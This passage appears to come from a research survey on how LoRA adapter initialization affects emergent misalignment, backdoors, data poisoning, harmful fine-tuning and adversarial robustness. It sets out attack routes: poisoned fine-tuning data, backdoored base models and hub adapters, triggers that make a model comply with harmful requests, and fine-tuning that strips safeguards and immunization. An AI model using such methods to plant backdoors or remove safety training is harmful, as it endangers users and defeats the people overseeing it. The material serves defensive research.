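In one experiment, Riché and colleagues wanted a model to learn to answer in French without becoming emergently misaligned. The main training data were dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 general conversations with answers rewritten to be misaligned. Inoculation prompting, an earlier method, adds an instruction to misbehave during training and removes it afterwards. The adapter suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, while the model learned about as much French.

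Across nine experiments, inoculation adapters strongly suppressed unwanted traits but kept less of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting did. Two variants with trainable gates, which adjust the frozen adapter's strength for each token, kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The intervals around these averages are wide. Inoculation adapters have the clearest advantage for behavior that a prompt can't produce, such as writing in an unfamiliar cipher or, in a safety-trained model, hate speech.

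Inoculation adapters also left fewer backdoors, which are trained behaviors that appear only with a trigger. After inoculation prompting, a prompt that resembled the original instruction, even one telling the model not to be evil, could bring the unwanted trait back. Riché and colleagues found no new backdoors from the basic inoculation adapter in three experiments. One gated variant had weak backdoors in one experiment, and the other gated variant had clear backdoors in two. An automated search on two of the models also found none from the basic adapter, though it can't rule out triggers it didn't try.

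In a control experiment, the frozen adapter worked best when it had been trained on the unwanted trait. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait reduced the unwanted behavior somewhat, but a random adapter of the same size gave about the same results as ordinary training. The experiments used a single random seed by default, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between training runs.

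Using an inoculation adapter differs from choosing an initialization, because the task adapter is still initialized as usual. When the frozen weights cancel the product of the adapter's initial values, the initialization affects only which parts of the full gradient G reach the adapter at first. An inoculation adapter changes the model's outputs and therefore changes G. Initializing the task adapter with the inoculation adapter's values would be a third method, and a risky one. If their product were not cancelled, the model would begin training with the harmful behavior and might keep some of it.

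### A test that varies only the start

Researchers could test this directly by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters from three different initializations. The adapters would go on matrices that write to the residual stream, where each column of B is a direction that can be compared with the persona direction.

| Start | Columns of B0 |
|---|---|
| Along the persona | One column along the persona direction, the others random and perpendicular to it |
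| Away from the persona | All columns random and perpendicular to the persona direction |
| Unrelated | One column along another meaningful direction, such as formal writing style, the others random and perpendicular to both |

The "away" start has to be perpendicular to the persona direction, because reversing the persona column would give an equivalent set of starts. Reversing the matching row of A0 as well restores the same product, and a random row is equally likely to have either sign. The away start is also close to an ordinary random one, since 32 random directions in 5,120 dimensions capture only about 0.6 percent of the persona direction's squared length. The most informative comparison is therefore between the persona start and the unrelated one.

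All three initializations need the same A0 and a B0 of the same size, with perpendicular columns of equal length. The experimenter should subtract the starting product of B0 and A0 from the frozen weights, so that the adapter doesn't change the model before training. The experimenter should also try several sizes of B0, because a very small B0 hardly affects the first update, as in SAILS. A second version of the experiment could leave the product in the model. Its sign would then matter, because the adapter could push activations toward or away from the persona before training begins.

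Each initialization needs its own learning-rate sweep with saved checkpoints, so that the experimenter can compare runs at equal training loss and equal update size. The test should use both insecure code and bad medical advice, because steering and full fine-tuning affected them differently. The persona direction should come from the original model, as Nadaf's did. The test questions should cover several tasks and should not be used to find that direction.

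For insecure code, the four individual LoRA rates that Drake and Eberstadt report (4.75, 5.1, 5.5 and 0.12 percent) have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. By the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 25 seeds per start. For bad medical advice, full fine-tuning of the 32B model had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If LoRA varies as much, detecting a difference of 3 points would take 12 seeds per start. Reusing each A0 and each data order with all three starts would reduce the noise and separate the two sources of variation.

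A calculation that takes less compute than full training could help decide which initializations to train. Subedi and colleagues suggest using loss gradients at the start of training to predict when an adapter's initial direction will matter for generated text. Nadaf similarly calculated how much the first Adam step on insecure code would favor misaligned answers over aligned ones. Across groups of questions, the result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change that training later produced. Much of that correlation reflects how easily some answers shift under any training, so a high value would only be a reason to run the full experiment.

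The amount of data may matter too. Subedi and colleagues saw the largest gains when the ratio of width to examples was above about 10. Here, with a width of 5,120 and 6,000 examples, the ratio is only 0.85. Repeating the test with 500 examples would raise it to about 10, but the test would be useful only if so few examples still cause emergent misalignment.

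## Backdoors, poisoned data and later harmful fine-tuning

In the emergent-misalignment experiments, the same researchers chose both the harmful data and the adapter's initialization. In a real attack, different people may control them, and an initialization can protect a model only if a defender chooses it.

Attackers can slip corrupted examples into data that a developer will use for fine-tuning. They can publish a base model with a backdoor and wait for others to fine-tune it on clean data. They can also take a safe model that someone else has released and fine-tune it on harmful data.

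| Attack | Who chooses the adapter's start |
|---|---|
| Corrupted examples in the fine-tuning data | The developer who runs the fine-tuning |
| Backdoor already in the base model | The user who fine-tunes that model |
| Backdoor in a downloaded adapter | The attacker who trained the adapter |
| Harmful fine-tuning of released weights | The attacker |
| Harmful fine-tuning through a provider's service | The provider |

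A developer whose fine-tuning data is corrupted has full control over the adapter's initialization only if it doesn't depend on that data. LoRA-GA and CorDA's task mode compute the initialization from a sample of the fine-tuning examples, so poisoned examples can influence it.

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one into a base model after only a quick check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data can reliably plant backdoors in adapters. Merging such an adapter puts the backdoor into the user's base model.

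### Why the size of a random start might matter

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, link the adapter's rank and the variance of its random initialization to how well the model resists corrupted data. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output on another. For a single layer under full fine-tuning, the kernel is the inner product x · x′. For an adapter with a random A0 and a zero B0, it is A0x · A0x′, the same overlap that determines the spillover between two inputs in the first step. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant throughout training, so in this theory the effect of the initialization does not fade.

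The overlap depends on the eigenvalues of A0ᵀA0, the factors by which this matrix scales inputs along different directions. If the entries of A0 have variance σ² and the rank r is far below the width n, then r eigenvalues are about nσ² and the rest are zero. Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n), so the nonzero eigenvalues are about 1/3. Under full fine-tuning, all n eigenvalues are 1.

Liang and colleagues argue that fewer and smaller eigenvalues make a backdoor harder to learn but make wrong labels more harmful. Suppose a layer takes two-dimensional inputs, where (1, 0) is an ordinary sentence and (1, 1) is the same sentence with a trigger added. If A0 = (1, 0), it maps both inputs to 1, so the adapter can't learn to treat the triggered sentence differently until A changes. But a wrong label on the triggered sentence then has the same effect as one on the ordinary sentence, so it damages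 the model's normal behavior. Full fine-tuning can separate the two inputs, so it can learn the backdoor and still classify the ordinary sentence correctly.

This argument works better for rank than for variance. Doubling A0 maps both inputs to 2, and the adapter still can't distinguish them. Scaling A0 multiplies every overlap by the same number and leaves the angles between the mapped inputs unchanged, so a smaller variance should mainly slow learning. The analysis also assumes that B starts at zero, so it doesn't cover PiSSA, LoRA-GA or SAILS.

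### Tests with corrupted data

Liang and colleagues tested two data-poisoning attacks on BERT-large, which they fine-tuned on six classification tasks with five seeds per setting. The first attack flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples. The second, a backdoor attack, added a trigger to some examples and gave all those examples the same label. Rank-8 LoRA lost more accuracy to flipped labels than full fine-tuning did, but it resisted the backdoor better, by up to 30 percent on some tasks.

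Raising the rank weakened both effects, as the theory predicts. However, the low-rank adapters used a learning rate of 0.00003, while the high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning used a rate ten times lower, which could explain part of the difference.

Liang and colleagues also varied the variance of A between 0.001/n and 2/n. Accuracy after training on clean data hardly changed. Under the backdoor attack, a smaller variance went with higher accuracy and less variation between seeds, as predicted. With flipped labels, the variance made little difference, although the theory predicts that a smaller variance does harm. They suggest that this is because A changes during real training, so its starting values don't fully determine the eigenvalues.

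They repeated the test with two other random starts, one Gaussian and one using the Xavier formula, another common way to set the scale of starting values. The table gives accuracy with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Random start | Variance scale | No poisoned data | 0.15% poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.33 | 93.0 ± 0.5 | 93.1 ± 0.1 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 93.0 ± 0.6 | 92.8 ± 0.3 |
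| Gaussian | 2 | 93.1 ± 0.6 | 92.6 ± 0.6 |
| Xavier | 0.33 | 93.2 ± 0.4 | 91.3 ± 1.3 |
| Xavier | 1 | 92.9 ± 0.3 | 90.0 ± 2.8 |
| Xavier | 2 | 93.1 ± 0.3 | 88.5 ± 6.4 |

The paper doesn't name the attack in this comparison, but it was probably the backdoor, because the poisoned Xavier models gave one label too often. For both initializations, average accuracy under attack falls as the variance rises, though with five seeds neither fall is clearly distinguishable from chance. The spread between seeds is stronger evidence, because the standard deviation at the largest variance is more than four times that at the smallest for both initializations. If the scores are normally distributed, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time in each case.

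Initializing A with smaller values may protect against backdoors by slowing learning, since under Adam a smaller A makes B learn more slowly. At the smallest variance Liang and colleagues tested, the entries of A are about 18 times smaller than usual, so B would learn about 18 times more slowly. Their runs lasted at most 10,000 steps with 8 examples each, so at a poisoning rate of 0.15 percent, training would include at most about 120 poisoned examples. With slower learning, the model could have enough time to learn the main task but not the backdoor. If so, a developer could get the same protection by changing the learning rates of A and B and keeping the usual initialization.

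Their one experiment with a generative language model didn't vary the adapter's initialization. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Alpaca with three different backdoors, each meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. LoRA offered little practical protection, since the backdoors worked 85 to 89 percent of the time with LoRA and 87 to 93 percent with full fine-tuning. These figures are consistent with a test of 99 requests, in which case the gaps between the two methods would be two to six answers.

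Initializations designed to preserve refusals may not protect against backdoors. Researchers tested SC-LoRA and GuardSpace on math data mixed with harmful examples, but those examples contained no trigger. A model can refuse every harmful request that lacks the trigger and still comply when the trigger appears.

### Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning

Small weight changes become a disadvantage when the base model already has a backdoor that the user wants fine-tuning to remove. They tend to preserve the model's existing behavior, including the backdoor.

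In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) fine-tuned backdoored versions of BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA on clean classification data. The attack success rate is the percentage of triggered inputs that the fine-tuned model still gives the attacker's label. The table shows this rate for SST-2, a set of movie reviews labeled positive or negative. OLoRA is the QR version, and RoRA is Luong and Chen's own method, applied here to the standard initialization.

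| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | Standard LoRA | PiSSA | OLoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 42.6 | 35.1 | 7.5 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| RoBERTa, rare word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 84.8 | 71.8 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 17.1 |
| LLaMA, rare word | 33.7 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 92.0 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 11.9 |

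Across all 18 combinations of model, trigger and data set, standard LoRA left the attack success rate at 84 percent or higher. PiSSA lowered the rate much more in a few cases with the rare-word trigger, but the rate was still above 94 percent in 14 of the 18 combinations. Full fine-tuning usually removed more of the backdoor, though not on CoLA, the grammar test, where the rate never fell below 98 percent.

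PiSSA's 57-point advantage over standard LoRA on BERT doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Luong and Chen copied the figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper, but for PiSSA, OLoRA and RoRA they report the best of several runs of their own. The backdoored models may also have differed.

They attribute LoRA's failure to the size and direction of its updates. Suppose the pretrained weights put the attacker's label 6 points ahead of the correct one on a triggered input, and the adapter raises the correct label by 0.5 points. The adapter's effect would have to be more than 12 times as large to change the answer. For a linear classifier, their general condition on the scaling factor s is

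s > (ρbd / ρeff) × (σpre / σΔ).

Here σpre and σΔ are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the update. The strength of the backdoor is ρbd, and ρeff measures how much more the update favors the correct label than it responds to the trigger. In BERT and RoBERTa, σΔ was far smaller than σpre. (The proof treats ρbd as an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, although the paper defines it as a lower limit. Setting ρbd to 1, its largest possible value, repairs the proof but raises the threshold.)

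During training, RoRA randomly drops pretrained weights so that the adapter has to learn more of the task itself, and it penalizes the adapter's overlap with the pretrained singular directions. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the pretrained weights. On SST-2, accuracy on clean reviews was at most 2.2 points below standard LoRA's. RoRA was less reliable on CoLA, where the sentence trigger still worked 60 percent of the time on BERT and 75 percent on RoBERTa.

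Dropping pretrained weights seems to matter more than the penalty. On LLaMA, dropping them lowered the rate from 100 to 23.0 percent with the rare word and to 12.8 percent with the sentence, while the penalty alone left it at 77.5 and 98.4 percent. The penalty is ‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖², where U and V hold pretrained singular directions. If U and V hold all the directions of a square matrix, the penalty equals ‖B‖² + ‖A‖², which is ordinary weight decay and favors no direction. The paper doesn't say how many directions the penalty uses.

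Luong and Chen also applied RoRA to PiSSA. This comparison of the two starts is fairer because they ran both versions themselves. The standard start had the lower attack success rate in all eight comparisons. The largest gap was on customer reviews with LLaMA and the sentence trigger, where the rate was 10.2 percent with the standard start and 94.4 percent with PiSSA. PiSSA's apparent advantage therefore didn't carry over to RoRA. RoRA's settings may have suited the standard start better, and its rescaling could work against PiSSA. If it enlarges all of BA, it also enlarges the pretrained components that PiSSA copied into the adapter, including any part of the backdoor they contain.

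Slow learning and small updates may prevent fine-tuning from adding a new backdoor, but they also make a backdoor already in the base model more likely to remain. An initialization that preserved all of the base model's behavior would also preserve any backdoor in it.

### After release, the next trainer picks the start

Once a developer has merged an adapter, each released layer contains a single matrix, W. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later can add a new adapter with starting values A1 and B1. If B1 is zero, the first step of plain gradient descent changes the layer's effective weights by −ηGA1ᵀA1, where η is the learning rate and G is the gradient with respect to those weights. The developer's starting values, A0 and B0, don't appear here, so they can matter only through their effect on W, which influences G. The later trainer can also skip adapters and update every weight.

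A fixed constraint can be lost in the same way. GuardSpace's projector limits the developer's own training, but the next trainer doesn't have to use it. Releasing the adapter separately doesn't help either, because a later trainer can merge or discard it.

Lasting protection would have to be a property of W itself. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers could not remove the safeguards produced by their training method, TAR, even with hundreds of fine-tuning steps. A related approach, model immunization, adjusts the weights before release so that a simulated harmful fine-tuning run fails.

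Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four immunization methods against fine-tuning that differed from the simulated version. They measured protection as the percentage by which immunization reduced performance on the harmful task after fine-tuning. A negative score means the immunized model learned the task better than the original model did.

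For image generators, the task was to imitate a particular artist's style. Protection fell for every artist when the researchers changed the training data, the fine-tuning settings or the form of the released weights. In one case, different data lowered protection from 23.6 to −1.5 percent. In another, rewriting the weights without changing the model's outputs lowered it from 30.5 to 7.0 percent. Some losses were smaller. With one method, protection for one artist fell only from 37.2 to 31.9 percent after several changes to the data.

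Li, Wang and colleagues call the rewritten weights a change of initialization, meaning the weights of the released model rather than an adapter's A and B matrices. As with adapters, two models with identical outputs can respond differently to training.

Even when the simulated fine-tuning used the same changed setting as the attacker, protection was still less than half its original level in nine of ten cases.

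The evidence for language models is narrower. It covers one immunization method on three small models, and only the training data changed. The immunized models gave harmful answers less than 5 percent of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary harmful examples, but 60 to 82 percent of the time after fine-tuning on altered data.

*TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on model safeguards, distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can modify, from closed models that customers fine-tune through the provider. The provider of a closed model is in a stronger position because it can choose the adapter's initialization and keep a projector in place throughout training, even if a customer's harmful data gets past its filters. The GuardSpace ablation suggests that the projector would matter more than the initialization.

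### Altered inputs

Attackers who have no access to training can still attack a finished model through its inputs. They can use jailbreak prompts, which worked less often against SAILS than against standard LoRA, or adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a mistake.

Researchers first studied how initialization affects robustness to adversarial examples in vision models. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image classifiers on deliberately altered images. With an ordinary pretrained model, LoRA and the other lightweight methods stayed below 20 percent accuracy under attack on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. They did much better with a pretrained model that had already learned to resist such attacks. Starting the final classification layer from trained rather than random values added 2.4 points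 of accuracy under attack, averaged over five data sets. Hua and colleagues did not vary the starting values of LoRA's A and B matrices.

No known follow-up varies those values in a language model. The closest study is *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* by Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025). They trained models to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, either directly or after training on one of the other subjects, and then attacked them by replacing words with synonyms. The earlier training made attacks more successful in 7 of 9 cases with LoRA and 18 of 21 with full fine-tuning. In the other two LoRA cases, both on political bias, attacks became less successful. For Gemma 2B, the success rate fell from 67.7 to 58.7 percent.

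Turbal and colleagues suggest that LoRA's random initialization contributes to these mixed results, because a new adapter contains no earlier knowledge that training could destroy. They didn't test this by changing the initialization. They also used LoRA only for their largest models, so the effects of LoRA and model size are hard to separate. For models that combine images and text, *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes LoRA's potential for improving robustness as largely unexplored.

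A larger adapter may make a model more sensitive to altered prompts, because when an alteration changes a layer's input by δ, the adapter adds BAδ to the change in the layer's output. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) therefore includes a training term that limits how much the adapter grows. With PiSSA, such a term should limit the adapter's change from initialization, BA − B0A0, instead of BA, because shrinking BA would weaken the strong pretrained components that PiSSA moved into the adapter.
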